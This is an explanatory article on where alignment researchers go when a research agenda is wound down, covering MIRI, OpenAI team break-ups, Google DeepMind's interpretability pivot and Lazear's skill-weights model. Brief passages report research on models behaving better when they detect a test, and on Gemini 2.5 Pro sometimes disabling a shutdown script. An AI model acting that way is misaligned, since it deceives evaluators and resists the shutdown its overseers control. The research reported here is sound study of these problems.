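# Redeploying alignment researchers after an agenda is wound down

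## What winding down an agenda means and where its researchers can go

AI alignment is research on making advanced AI systems act as their designers and users intend. Much of this work is organised into research agendas. An agenda is a shared set of problems, methods and assumptions about how to make AI safe that guides a group's work for years. A wind-down is a deliberate decision to stop funding or staffing an agenda, whether or not the organisation behind it survives. Redeployment is the movement of the people who worked on the agenda to other work, whoever arranges it.

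Alignment agendas do not correspond one-to-one with employers. On AI Watch, a website that tracks people and organisations in the field, Issa Rice keeps a table of fifteen alignment agendas and the people and institutions attached to each (the site's data run to June 2024). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit long based in Berkeley, California, is listed with two of them, as is OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is listed with her name and no institution. An employer can close while the same people continue its agenda elsewhere. It can also drop an agenda but keep its offices, donors and most of its staff, so the closure of an organisation and the wind-down of an agenda need separate evidence.

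The break-up of a team causes more confusion, because it makes the news. A company can dissolve a team and have the same people working on the same problems under another manager the next day, so the agenda continues. A change of emphasis is milder. Around the end of 2018, Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, stopped treating learning and decision-making as separate problems and adopted an approach based on learning theory, as MIRI (2019) reported in its fundraising post for that year. He kept his employer, his colleagues and, broadly, his research question, so nobody needed to redeploy him. To call something a wind-down, one has to show that hardly anyone still has paid time for the old problems and methods a year or so later, and that somebody chose this.

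The researchers in the cases below move between five kinds of work. One is agent foundations, which is mathematical and philosophical research on what agents are and how they reason, meant to give alignment a theoretical basis. Two examples are Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which describe an agent and its surroundings without assuming a fixed boundary between them, and infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alex Appel developed for reasoners whose hypotheses may all be wrong. MIRI (2020) considered these its most interesting public work of that year.

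Interpretability researchers try to work out which computations inside a trained neural network produce its behaviour. Evaluations test what an AI system can do, or is inclined to do. The research organisation FAR.AI has an example of each on its page for its researcher Adam Gleave. One is an openly released network for studying how planning arises through learning, and the other is a benchmark that measures how willing language models are to try to persuade people on harmful topics.

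Technical governance uses technical knowledge to design or assess rules for AI, such as evaluation standards or ways to verify an agreement. One topic, described in GovAI's staff profile *Ben Bucknall*, is how much access to an AI system outside researchers need to study and test it. Another, which Miles Brundage named in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, is how a company can credibly demonstrate safety without giving away valuable secrets. Communications work explains AI risk to the public and policymakers. Steven Adler once led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI and now writes a newsletter on managing advanced AI, according to Lawfare's *Steven Adler*.

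### MIRI's wind-down of 2020

In 2017 MIRI started research directions that it kept mostly private. Nate Soares, its executive director, later described the part he cared about most as an attempt to find workable new foundations for alignable AI that bypassed gradient descent, the step-by-step method used to train today's neural networks. MIRI did a significant part of its work at the time in Haskell, a programming language that few machine-learning groups use.

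The research team was growing right up to the end. By December 2019 MIRI had added eight research staff in two years and expected a ninth in February, bringing the team to 20, including one person on a six-month trial. It planned to hire about ten more by the end of 2021 and projected spending $6.8 million in 2020, up from around $6 million in 2019. These figures cover all of MIRI's research; it gave no separate count for the 2017 directions. Soares told donors that progress had been slower than he expected but steady, and that he foresaw more exciting results before too long.

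Twelve months later Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope left in it to keep their main efforts there. He did not know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the domain or the underlying theory. Part of his reasoning was that alignment had to be solved before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, so a group should drop a line of research that is moving too slowly even if the ideas behind it are sound.

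MIRI's leaders could have paid for another year of the agenda, so a lack of money does not explain their decision to end it. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, with most of the overshoot due to moving staff out of the city during the pandemic. That year it received $4.38 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from others. It expected to spend between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021 and held no winter fundraiser. "Our funding situation is good," MIRI told its newsletter readers. MIRI is the only source for its reasons, but its finances are consistent with them.

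MIRI stayed open and continued much of its other research. The 2017 directions had been its largest focus, but its other work included Garrabrant's and Kosoy's research and Evan Hubinger's comparison of eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI. MIRI's leaders had no successor agenda ready. They were considering whether to host a wider mix of approaches, explore and then commit to something entirely new, or continue some of the 2017 ideas in another form.

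MIRI described three outcomes for its staff, without names or numbers. Some were leaving for different work because MIRI was turning away from lines of research to which they were "particularly suited". Some were trying to rescue the 2017 research, and others were moving to different experiments. The wind-down was untidy, since a few people were still paid to work on the old problems, but it still counts as one because the leadership deliberately withdrew its main effort.

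Individual careers add a little more evidence, and Edward Kmett's is the best example for a specialist. He is known in the Haskell world for popularising lenses, a tool for reaching into parts of larger data structures. MIRI hired him with initial support from a donor (MIRI, 2018) to improve programming languages that are both fast and open to formal proof. He also helped with engineering projects and brought in recruits through his contacts. He then became head of software at Groq, which designs chips for running AI models.

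Kmett's move to Groq was an exit from the field, judging by the nature of Groq's business. But in his own profile, he describes the aim as making AI hardware more useful for things "we can actually reason about", which is close to what MIRI hired him to do. A count of researchers who "left" will therefore depend on whether it is based on employer or motive.

Buck Shlegeris, the contact for the workshops from which MIRI drew many of its hires, moved to another alignment agenda. Since mid-2021 he has worked on empirical alignment at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that he now runs, according to Redwood's *Buck Shlegeris*. Ben Weinstein-Raun, an engineer, has held positions at MIRI, Redwood and Ought, another AI safety group, according to Rice. The publication list *Benjamin Weinstein-Raun* includes a 2024 paper on screening orders for synthetic DNA, a survey of AI researchers about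 the future of AI, and two papers from 2025 and 2026 on language models that resist shutdown.

Hubinger, by contrast, made an ordinary job change. He left MIRI after three years to become a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, and he wrote in *Why I'm joining Anthropic* that the move reflected no substantive change in his beliefs about AI safety. At MIRI he had worked on inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained system ends up with the goal its training rewarded, in connection with a proposal from outside MIRI. Counting him among the researchers displaced by the wind-down would overstate how many were successfully redeployed.

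This evidence is too limited to estimate what percentage of the team took each path. The four careers traced, from a team of about 20, are the ones that left a public trail, and people who quietly took ordinary software jobs are the least likely to have left one. The sources also don't link Shlegeris's or Weinstein-Raun's departure to the end of the 2017 research. AI Watch can't settle the timing either, because 6,172 of its 9,061 recorded positions have no end date. Some of those positions were still current, and for many others nobody had entered the date.

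### Three team break-ups at OpenAI

OpenAI has dissolved several safety-related teams since 2024. The cases differ a good deal when it comes to redeployment, although news coverage tends to treat them as a single story of decline, which may be fair for some purposes.

OpenAI launched the Superalignment team in July 2023 and gave it four years to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The team had a research agenda, with a defined problem, a stated assumption (that current alignment techniques would not scale to superintelligence) and a method that had begun to yield results, including a paper on using smaller models to control larger ones. In May 2024 its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned within days of each other. OpenAI then dissolved the team and folded its work into broader research, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fortune (2024). Gizmodo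 reported that John Schulman, a co-founder whose group fine-tuned models after training, took over research on the risks of more powerful systems. Leike said that his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed.

Formally, the team ended and the agenda continued, but Schulman, the agenda's new head, left for Anthropic in August, as the newsletter Obsolete noted. The same month, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left. That is one person's count, and it covers more than the Superalignment team. Still, within four months the agenda had lost its founders, its dedicated team and its new head, which were most of what made it an agenda inside OpenAI. The team's break-up is therefore best described as having turned into a partial wind-down of the agenda, although OpenAI never announced that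 it was giving up the problem.

The AGI Readiness team, led by Brundage, advised OpenAI on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI. The team was disbanded when he resigned in October 2024. According to Brundage, the Economic Research group, until recently a sub-team of AGI Readiness, moved under the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Brundage also worked with Josh Achiam to transfer some projects to a new Mission Alignment team. The rest of the staff went to various other teams, but Fortune (2024) noted that Brundage had not specified how the company was redeploying them.

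AGI Readiness worked on a set of policy questions more than a single agenda. Its economic research survived because it kept its own group and gained a senior sponsor. Whether the rest survived depends partly on what happened to the work that moved to Mission Alignment, which was itself short-lived.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced Josh Achiam's mission alignment team in September 2024. By February 2026 OpenAI had disbanded it and moved its seven employees elsewhere in the company, and Achiam had become chief futurist, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed. Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist* describes the team as helping to explain OpenAI's mission and the impact of AI to employees and the public, and checking internal operations against that mission. Unlike Superalignment, it had no research programme on controlling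 superhuman systems, although the names are similar and Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left* tentatively treats it as Superalignment's successor. A company spokesperson could not say where the members had gone but said that they were doing similar work, according to the Ukrainian outlet dev.ua. Disbanding the team therefore ended no research agenda, unless it also ended the projects inherited from AGI Readiness, which OpenAI has not accounted for.

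People can disagree about whether a team has been "disbanded" even when they agree on what happened to it. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shut its Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied it. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) found that both sides agreed on the new arrangement, in which senior staff in existing teams were in charge of separate subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI added that its research leaders in these areas all reported to the head of safety. Nobody appears to have lost a job, and Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness, moved to studying AI systems that improve themselves. On those facts, the assessment of catastrophic risk continues but is divided among teams, and it is too early to know how well they will coordinate.

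### Five destinations, and who chooses

The cases so far cover most of the places a researcher can go after a wind-down. They fall into five destinations, based on what the researcher keeps.

| Destination | What the researcher keeps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reassignment in the same organisation | The employer | MIRI staff who moved to new experiments in 2020 |
| The same agenda elsewhere | The problems and methods | Former members of MIRI's Agent Foundations team seeking their own funding |
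| Another alignment agenda | Technical work on making AI safe | Shlegeris, from MIRI to Redwood Research |
| Governance or communications | The concern with AI risk | Brundage, from OpenAI to independent policy work |
| Exit from the field | General skills | Kmett, from MIRI to Groq |

Researchers who want to continue the same agenda elsewhere need to find a new funder. After MIRI closed its Agent Foundations team in 2024, a commenter on its June newsletter (MIRI, 2024) saw no better model yet than individuals applying for funding separately. A whole organisation can also change direction, as MIRI did when it turned from technical research towards policy and communications (MIRI, 2024).

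Reassignment may be the least stable of the five, though it looks like the safest. Schulman left about three months after he took over Superalignment's work. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that Achiam had left by August 2026, roughly six months after he became chief futurist. Both were senior people with plenty of other offers, so their exits are weak evidence about junior staff. But when a company reports on the day of a break-up that everyone has a new post, it shows only where people start. It would be more useful to know where they are a year or two later, and OpenAI has not published that for any of its teams.

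Who makes the decision also varies. MIRI's leaders ended their agenda based on their own judgment of its prospects, with no sign that donors pushed them. OpenAI dissolved Superalignment after Leike and Sutskever resigned. Brundage's departure and the break-up of his team were announced together. Management dissolved Mission Alignment while its leader was still in place. No funder cut off the money in any of these cases, so we can learn little from them about wind-downs that start with a funder.

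Leaders, funders and researchers can want different things even when they all care about the same risks. Soares still had some hope for the theory behind the 2017 research, but stopped because trying to rescue it would take time away from looking for a better plan. That is sensible for a director. A researcher who has spent three years on the theory, and whose best skills may be worth much less outside it, can just as sensibly want to continue at another organisation. A funder that supports several organisations need not mind which one employs the researcher, but a director usually does mind, since losing a good researcher hurts the organisation even if the field as a whole gains.

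Researchers at a company face other pressures too. TNW reported that OpenAI described its 2026 reorganisation as streamlining, ahead of an expected stock-market listing, and that Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests". Brundage left for different reasons. He wanted to publish on more topics than the company's review process comfortably allowed, and he thought people would trust his policy views more if he had no employer in the industry. He had helped to write the publication rules and thought some constraint reasonable. Obsolete suggested that his polite wording hid a larger frustration. That is possible, but his stated reasons are enough to explain why a comfortable reassignment would not have kept him.

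The parties can also disagree about why an agenda stalled, and the reason affects where its researchers should go. If MIRI's execution was at fault, another group might succeed with the same ideas, and the people who know those ideas best should probably stay with them. If the domain was too hard for the time available, the researchers are still capable and should move to something quicker. If the theory itself was flawed, continuing it elsewhere would waste more years. Soares could not tell from the inside which of these was true. A researcher attached to the theory has an obvious motive to blame the execution, and a director has an obvious motive to blame the difficulty. A funder asked to pay for a second attempt would have had to judge between these explanations with most of the research unpublished.

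## Which skills carry over from one alignment agenda to another

Even a researcher who can't tell why an agenda failed has to decide where to go next, and that depends largely on which of their skills another employer can use. General skills, such as writing clearly and noticing early that a project is going nowhere, are useful in most research or policy work. Method skills carry over between agendas that use the same methods. Someone who can prove theorems can contribute to agent foundations or learning theory, and a good machine-learning engineer can work on interpretability, evaluations or almost any other experimental agenda. Experimental design is a method skill that is close to general, since policy researchers sometimes need it too.

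Agenda-specific skills are worth much less outside that agenda. Someone who had spent two years on MIRI's 2017 research would know which of its ideas had failed and which might still work. Hardly any other employer could use that knowledge, especially as MIRI had published so little of the work. But if a second organisation took up the agenda, the knowledge would be valuable there.

### Lazear's skill-weights model

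Economists usually divide what people learn at work into general human capital, which makes them more productive at many firms, and firm-specific human capital, which makes them more productive only at their current firm. The standard examples of firm-specific capital, such as knowing where the toilets are, seem too minor to explain how much pay can rise the longer someone stays at one firm. To explain such raises, Lazear (2003) proposed in *Firm-Specific Human Capital* that all skills are general, in that other firms use each of them, but that firms want them in different proportions.

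His example is a small Silicon Valley start-up that sells tax-optimisation software. Its managers need to know some tax law, economics and Java programming. Many firms use each of these skills, but hardly any use all three in the same amounts. A manager who leaves will probably find a job that uses two of the skills and little of the third.

With two skills, A and B, a worker's potential earnings at a firm are

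y = λA + (1 − λ)B

where λ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the firm puts on skill A. Someone who moves from a firm with weight λ₁ to a firm with weight λ₂ loses

Δ = (λ₁ − λ₂)(A − B).

A worker loses by moving only if the two firms weight the skills differently and the worker is better at one skill than the other. The worker can also gain, in which case Δ is negative. Lazear expects this mainly among people who never thought they would stay long, since they build a mix of skills that suits the market instead of their current employer.

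The same reasoning implies that the expected loss is larger for workers who were confident of staying and for those whose employer wanted an unusual mix of skills. It is smaller when workers have more jobs to choose from, which Lazear models by letting the worker draw two job offers instead of one and take the one closer to the old job. The model also implies that workers who are unlikely to find another firm that wants their whole mix of skills won't pay the full cost of learning it, so the firm has to pay a share even though the training looks general. The published version (Lazear 2009) keeps this result.

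Lazear wrote about wages in ordinary firms and did not test his model on researchers. Pay is also a poor guide to how useful someone's alignment research is. Only the model's logic carries over, but it fits agent foundations well. The work needs an unusual mix of skills, very few organisations pay for it, and people who join usually expect to spend years on it. On this model, agent foundations researchers should lose more by moving than, say, an engineer who runs evaluations.

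Lazear treats traditional firm-specific knowledge as an extreme and unrealistic case in which only one firm values a skill. The case may be more realistic in research than in business, because detailed knowledge of an unpublished agenda can be worth close to nothing elsewhere.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher scores 9 out of 10 in mathematics, 3 in engineering, 5 in experiments and 6 in writing. Each column below shows how much a job in one area depends on each skill. All the numbers are invented.

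| Skill | Score | Agent foundations | Interpretability | Technical governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 9 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Engineering | 3 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Experiments | 5 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Writing | 6 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| **Value in the job** | | **7.60** | **4.65** | **5.60** |

The value in a job is the sum of the scores, each multiplied by its weight. For agent foundations this gives 5.4 + 0.15 + 0.25 + 1.8 = 7.6. For interpretability it gives 0.9 + 1.35 + 1.5 + 0.9 = 4.65, and for technical governance 0.9 + 0.45 + 1.25 + 3.0 = 5.6.

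If the agent foundations job disappears, the researcher loses about a quarter of their value by moving to technical governance and nearly two-fifths by moving to interpretability. The loss is greater for interpretability even though it is technical alignment research, like agent foundations, and governance isn't. Jobs that are close in subject can still need different mixes of skills. Studies of the pivot penalty, the fall in a work's measured impact as it moves further from the researcher's earlier work, mostly capture the distance between subjects.

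Now suppose the researcher spends a year on engineering and raises that score from 3 to 7. Interpretability rises to 6.45 and technical governance to 6.2, so interpretability moves ahead of governance. This happens only once the engineering score passes about 6.2. At an engineering score of 6, governance still leads slightly, by 6.05 to 6.0. Agent foundations ranks first throughout, with a score of 7.8 after the full year of training, but that doesn't help the researcher if nobody is funding the work.

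A researcher who spends the year on engineering instead of starting in governance at once gives up 5.6 points of work to gain 0.85 points a year afterwards, and needs more than six years to make up the loss. On these numbers, someone who thinks the most important decisions about AI will come within five years should go straight into governance. Even someone with more time might do better to practise writing, because raising their writing score from 6 to 8 would bring technical governance to 6.6, which is higher than interpretability after the engineering year.

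The model treats a point of value in one agenda as equal to a point in another, although a mediocre contribution to a promising agenda can be worth more than an excellent one to a hopeless agenda. It lets strength in one skill make up for any weakness in another, but real jobs often have minimum standards. It omits motivation, and a researcher who finds governance dull may never produce the 5.6. It also omits judgement about which problems are worth working on, and the effect of colleagues, who can make the same person far more or less productive. The careers of the MIRI group discussed below depended on these last factors at least as much as on anyone's scores.

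### What hiring organisations look for

MATS, a mentorship programme for new AI safety researchers, has twice asked the field's employers what they need. In the winter and spring of 2024, it held 31 anonymous interviews with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts. The interviews led yams, Jones and colleagues (the first is a forum username) to describe three types of researcher. Connectors are strong conceptual thinkers who link theory to experiments and often start new lines of work. Iterators run many experiments quickly and use the results to decide what to try next. Amplifiers know enough to be useful researchers but contribute most by managing people and projects and by communicating.

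Iterators were in demand almost everywhere. The safety teams of the big AI companies most wanted iterators, followed by amplifiers. Technical organisations with fewer than ten staff preferred iterators to machine-learning engineers, while those with ten to thirty staff wanted amplifiers first because they had grown enough to need managers. Few employers wanted connectors. In most small organisations, the founder was already a connector and had hired the other staff to pursue the founder's idea. Funders of independent researchers saw plenty of talented applicants but would have preferred more proposals within a few established directions and fewer speculative new agendas.

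People leaving agent foundations were at a disadvantage because their work is mostly conceptual. But two of the four people whom yams and colleagues named as exemplary connectors were Shlegeris and Hubinger, both formerly of MIRI. The MATS staff noted that most connectors can also design and run experiments. Conceptual ability seems to have transferred well when combined with skill in a method that employers wanted, and much less well by itself.

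Displaced researchers already have the knowledge that takes longest to acquire, which gives them one advantage over outsiders. The MATS staff thought that people learn to reason about AI safety mainly by spending a lot of time doing so, and that organisations can hardly ever hire connectors from outside the field. An iterator from outside may need six months or more of extra training. Someone who leaves a theoretical agenda lacks skills that universities, companies and bootcamps know how to teach.

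They may still be unable to learn enough of those skills. Nearly every job at the big AI companies requires very good software development, and many developers risk "drowning" in such large codebases. A researcher who scores 5 in engineering may therefore be of almost no use there, however good their mathematics, and the weighted sum in the worked example would not show this.

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 more hiring managers, research leads and funders. MATS found that employers still preferred iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over more of the day-to-day experimental work. They also expected to need fewer junior people for technical tasks within two to five years. Senior engineers were getting much more out of AI coding tools than juniors, who tended to accept bad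 code because they couldn't see what was wrong with it.

If these employers are right, the year of engineering training looks riskier than it did in the worked example. The weight on engineering could fall while the researcher is still learning, and AI tools are most likely to replace middling engineers. Employers found research taste hardest to get, which is the ability to choose promising directions and set priorities without constant guidance. A good researcher can bring that from one agenda to another. But it is much harder to prove to an employer than programming skill, which can be tested, and work on a failed agenda isn't obvious evidence of it.

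Organisations avoid taking risks on newcomers because few senior staff have time to supervise them. They most trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or what a colleague who has worked with the candidate says. A joint project with someone at the new organisation may therefore improve a displaced researcher's chances of being hired more than a course would. This finding is plausible, though MATS has an interest in it because it runs a fellowship that provides this kind of contact.

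Employers hiring for governance jobs said that technically strong candidates often didn't know how government institutions work, and that they could learn much of this only by working in or near government. The governance column in the worked example has no row for that knowledge, so its 5.6 is probably too high for a mathematician who has never dealt with government.

In interviews like these, employers say what they want, but they may hire differently. MATS describes its 2025 findings as impressions, not a quantitative study, and few of the interviews were about governance. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, Teichman replied that MATS had not formally checked. Demand for amplifiers, at least, seems to have lasted. About a year and a half after the first report, Ryan Kidd of MATS told the podcast Into AI Safety that training them was the field's low-hanging fruit.

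### The MIRI group of 2022–23

Thomas Kwa started work at MIRI in September 2022, in a small team with Vivek Hebbar and Peter Barnett. James Lucassen and Thomas Larsen joined from MATS around January 2023, and Jeremy Gillen in May. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) is a long written dialogue about the year, to which Gillen, Hebbar and Barnett also contributed. It is unusually frank about what the team members learned and wanted to do next.

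The group first studied the "sharp left turn", Soares's idea that, as an AI system becomes more capable, its abilities may extend to new situations further than its good behaviour does. They asked how various alignment agendas would fail if this happened and whether anyone could repair them. Later they moved to the more abstract study of idealised minds that pursue goals.

Gillen described a typical piece of work in which he wanted a simple model of an agent that could improve its beliefs about the world without changing what its goal meant. He started with an agent that represented the world as a Bayes net, a graph of variables linked by probabilities, so that it could replace one part with a more detailed version without changing the rest. Barnett pointed out that this agent couldn't plan to gather evidence. When they tried to fix that, they found that the agent had to predict its own future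 planning, a problem that had motivated some of MIRI's older research. Gillen didn't think they had discovered anything new to others, but he had practised turning a vague worry into a model small enough to work through on paper, a skill that any theoretical agenda could use.

By March 2023 Kwa had decided that the project was not producing enough concrete problems, and he cut his time on it to a quarter. The team usually dropped a line of work after a few days to a few months because it was intractable or irrelevant. Kwa blamed the team's inexperience, Soares's eccentric methods and the difficulty of communicating with him. Soares talked to them for about four hours a day, one week in six. He kept most of his detailed ideas from them because he thought the ideas might also help people build more powerful AI.

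Gillen agreed that they had failed to solve any part of alignment, and thought that poor communication had roughly halved their speed, but said he had learned more in those months than at any other time in his life. Barnett felt that the team had begun to understand what Soares wanted too late, in June 2023. Soares replied that he had been reluctant from the start to give the project much personal attention, and that the hopes behind it were mainly other people's. Hebbar was still working on a direction he had begun at the end of June. This is a less clear example of a wind-down than the one in 2020, because nobody in the dialogue mentions a formal decision to stop, and some members continued the work after it had gradually ended for others.

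Secrecy made things worse. Because the aim was to absorb Soares's way of thinking, the members found it hard to tell which ideas they could share, and they shared little. When they eventually talked to Shlegeris, he raised problems that Kwa said would have made him leave earlier if he had heard them sooner. The members also had less finished work to show a future employer than an open project of the same length might have produced.

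Three of the members went on to different work. Kwa did interpretability research through MATS and then joined the technical staff of METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, according to METR's *Thomas Kwa*. Barnett stayed at MIRI and moved to its Technical Governance Team, where he works on the uses and limits of AI evaluations and their role in regulation, according to MIRI's page for the team. Gillen has returned to agent foundations on a new team at an organisation called Resolution, according to Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*.

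These moves fairly closely follow what each of them told Bird Concept and colleagues in September 2023. Kwa wanted problems with better feedback and was most excited about interpretability and control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they can't be trusted. He admitted that he had little machine-learning experience, so he was moving into an area where he was weak. Barnett was already wondering whether the technical problem was too hard and whether he should work on communication and politics instead. He felt he had learned to see why a given alignment proposal would fail, which sounds like useful preparation for judging what an evaluation can show. Gillen planned to practise on problems as similar as possible to the old ones.

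Kwa and Gillen had worked on the same project, with the same mentor and overlapping colleagues, so their skills must have been fairly similar, but they had different tastes. Kwa was frustrated by the lack of concrete problems. Gillen found this odd, because he thought they were there to learn how to produce concrete problems. Any skill-weights calculation would have missed this difference, which probably explains more about where they went than their abilities do.

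The comparison of where the researchers went next is based on half the group, because Hebbar explained only why he was continuing, and Lucassen and Larsen did not take part in the dialogue.

Even with all six, a group like this couldn't show how often alignment researchers succeed in changing agendas, because its members weren't a random sample. Soares recalled that Hebbar had asked him to mentor "me and some of my friends", and the later recruits came through MATS or through earlier work with the members. They were young and already committed to AI safety when they arrived. Barnett had already worked on reward learning at another research centre. None had spent a decade on one theory, and Lazear's reasoning suggests that a short time on an agenda should leave people with a fairly portable mix of skills. A senior theorist might find the same moves much harder.

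The three careers show that people can move from an abstract and largely unsuccessful project into evaluations or governance within a few years, and that one of them chose to return to the theory. They don't show that the year at MIRI helped. Kwa thought he understood alignment much better by the end, but he pointed out that the whole field had gained more concrete research directions over the same period, so he might have improved anywhere.

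### A shorter move at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed direction but stayed at the company and kept working on interpretability. In an earlier progress update, Google DeepMind listed the team's two main goals as studying the basic science of sparse autoencoders and scaling them to larger models. A sparse autoencoder is an extra neural network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Researchers hoped each feature would correspond to a concept a person could recognise, and that the full set would make a model's workings readable.

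In March 2025 the team announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority, according to AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an article sceptical of the whole field. In the announcement, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues argued that if the technique was ever going to achieve something ambitious, it should already make some new task possible. They chose detecting users with harmful intentions as their test task. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and tested them on kinds of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) that were absent from the training data.

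The team expected a probe restricted to a few sparse-autoencoder features to do better on the new jailbreaks, since it would have less chance to pick up accidental patterns in the training data, but ordinary linear probes beat it. The sparse autoencoders did help the team find and clean up accidental patterns in the dataset, although the team thought simpler methods might have found them too. The team did not consider these results enough on their own to change direction. Other groups had also reported poor results on probing, steering models and making models forget things, and the few successes seemed rather contrived.

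Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, thought they were drawing the wrong conclusion. He argued that even a perfect sparse autoencoder might not produce probes that generalise better, so the experiment did not show how good the autoencoders were. He also thought that when a method from outside interpretability beats sparse autoencoders at a task, this should usually lower one's confidence in interpretability as a whole, not just in that tool. If only the tool is at fault, the researchers can switch to another and keep nearly all their skills, but if interpretability itself is less useful than they had hoped, they may have to move further from their current work.

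Around the start of December 2025, Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, and Nanda presented the argument in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025). The team had given up trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. It now starts from a problem that matters for safety and looks for a proxy task, a measurable test on today's models that shows whether the researchers are making progress. The team readily conceded that much of this work was no longer mechanistic interpretability in the old sense, and argued that people with the field's skills should apply them wherever they help most.

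Several tools remained useful after an agenda was wound down. The best example is from tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which found a misalignment rate of 0%. The model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this awareness. When they subtracted it, a technique called steering, the misalignment rate rose to roughly 8%. The best steering direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders, the field's most elaborate tool, didn't improve on it despite years of effort. The researchers' experience of working inside models was very useful here, but expertise in sparse autoencoders added little.

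Sparse autoencoders have kept a smaller role. Google DeepMind still considers them powerful for discovering things that nobody thought to look for, and its team has released Gemma Scope 2, a suite of sparse autoencoders and related tools for the company's Gemma 3 models. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he has become "a big convert to probes" because they are simple and boring and they work.

Careful experimental design was the habit that carried over best. An interpretability researcher might use activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal activity to see how the output changes, and has to rule out other explanations for the change. Google DeepMind sees little difference between that and working out the smallest useful edit to a prompt. Its team didn't need to examine Gemini 2.5 Pro's internal activity to study why the model sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down.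 The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to make clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

The team had to drop other habits. It had spent much of 2024 judging sparse autoencoders by how accurately they reproduced a model's activity, and later admitted that it didn't know what a given level of error meant for anything it cared about. It had also preferred sophisticated methods, and now tries the simplest first. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but the team aims to drop a direction that shows no sign of working within about two weeks. By contrast, Barnett thought the MIRI group had often lost several months on work that Soares didn't consider promising.

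This is the team's own account, and a team that wants others to follow it has reason to stress how well its skills transfer. It also had advantages that most displaced researchers lack, including a stable employer and access to Gemini. Still, the Anthropic case is some evidence from outside the team, and the team's list of useful skills is believable because the team also names those that turned out to be less useful.

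Some researchers think the move was a mistake, or at least that the rest of the field shouldn't copy it. Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving his personal opinion, defended the aim of fully understanding neural networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). He compared less ambitious methods to fixing a program by printing a few values at a time instead of using a debugger, which would show at once which assumptions were wrong. He also argued that future AI systems will differ from today's, and that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

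In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each made up of 64 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison isn't quite fair, as Gao acknowledged, because his team trains new models that are easier to interpret. He also thought the field had good ways to measure progress, since every existing technique still scores zero on the strictest tests. One critic commented that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in their head, and that aiming only for decent approximate explanations is hard to distinguish from the pragmatic approach. The critic still wanted most of the ambitious work to continue. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025), a response to both camps, credits each with something the other lacks.

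This disagreement is fairly good for a researcher who has spent years on circuits. Someone who thinks Google DeepMind gave up too early can look to OpenAI's work on sparse circuits or Anthropic's work on tracing circuits in large models, and someone who agrees with the team can apply much of the same knowledge to its new problems. In Lazear's terms, the market for interpretability skills is thick, at least by the standards of AI safety, so a researcher can change employers or aims without changing skills much. A mathematician leaving agent foundations has far fewer options.

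## What changing research direction costs

A mathematician who leaves agent foundations usually has to take up very different work, and nobody has measured how much such moves set alignment researchers back. The best evidence is about scientists and inventors in general. *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compared millions of papers and patents with their authors' earlier work. It found a "pivot penalty" for both, meaning that the further new work was from the earlier work, the less impact it had. Nature published the study in 2025 as *The Pivot Penalty in Research*.

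### How to measure a pivot

Hill and colleagues calculate the size of a pivot from the journals that a paper cites. They count how often each journal appears in the new paper's references, and how often each appeared in the references of everything the author published in the previous three years. Each set of counts forms a vector, and the pivot size is one minus the cosine similarity of the two:

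pivot size = 1 − (P · N) / (|P| |N|)

P is the vector for the author's past work and N the vector for the new paper. To get P · N, one multiplies the two entries for each journal and adds up the results. |P| is the length of P, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A pivot of 0 means the paper draws on the same mix of journals as before, and a pivot of 1 means it cites none of them.

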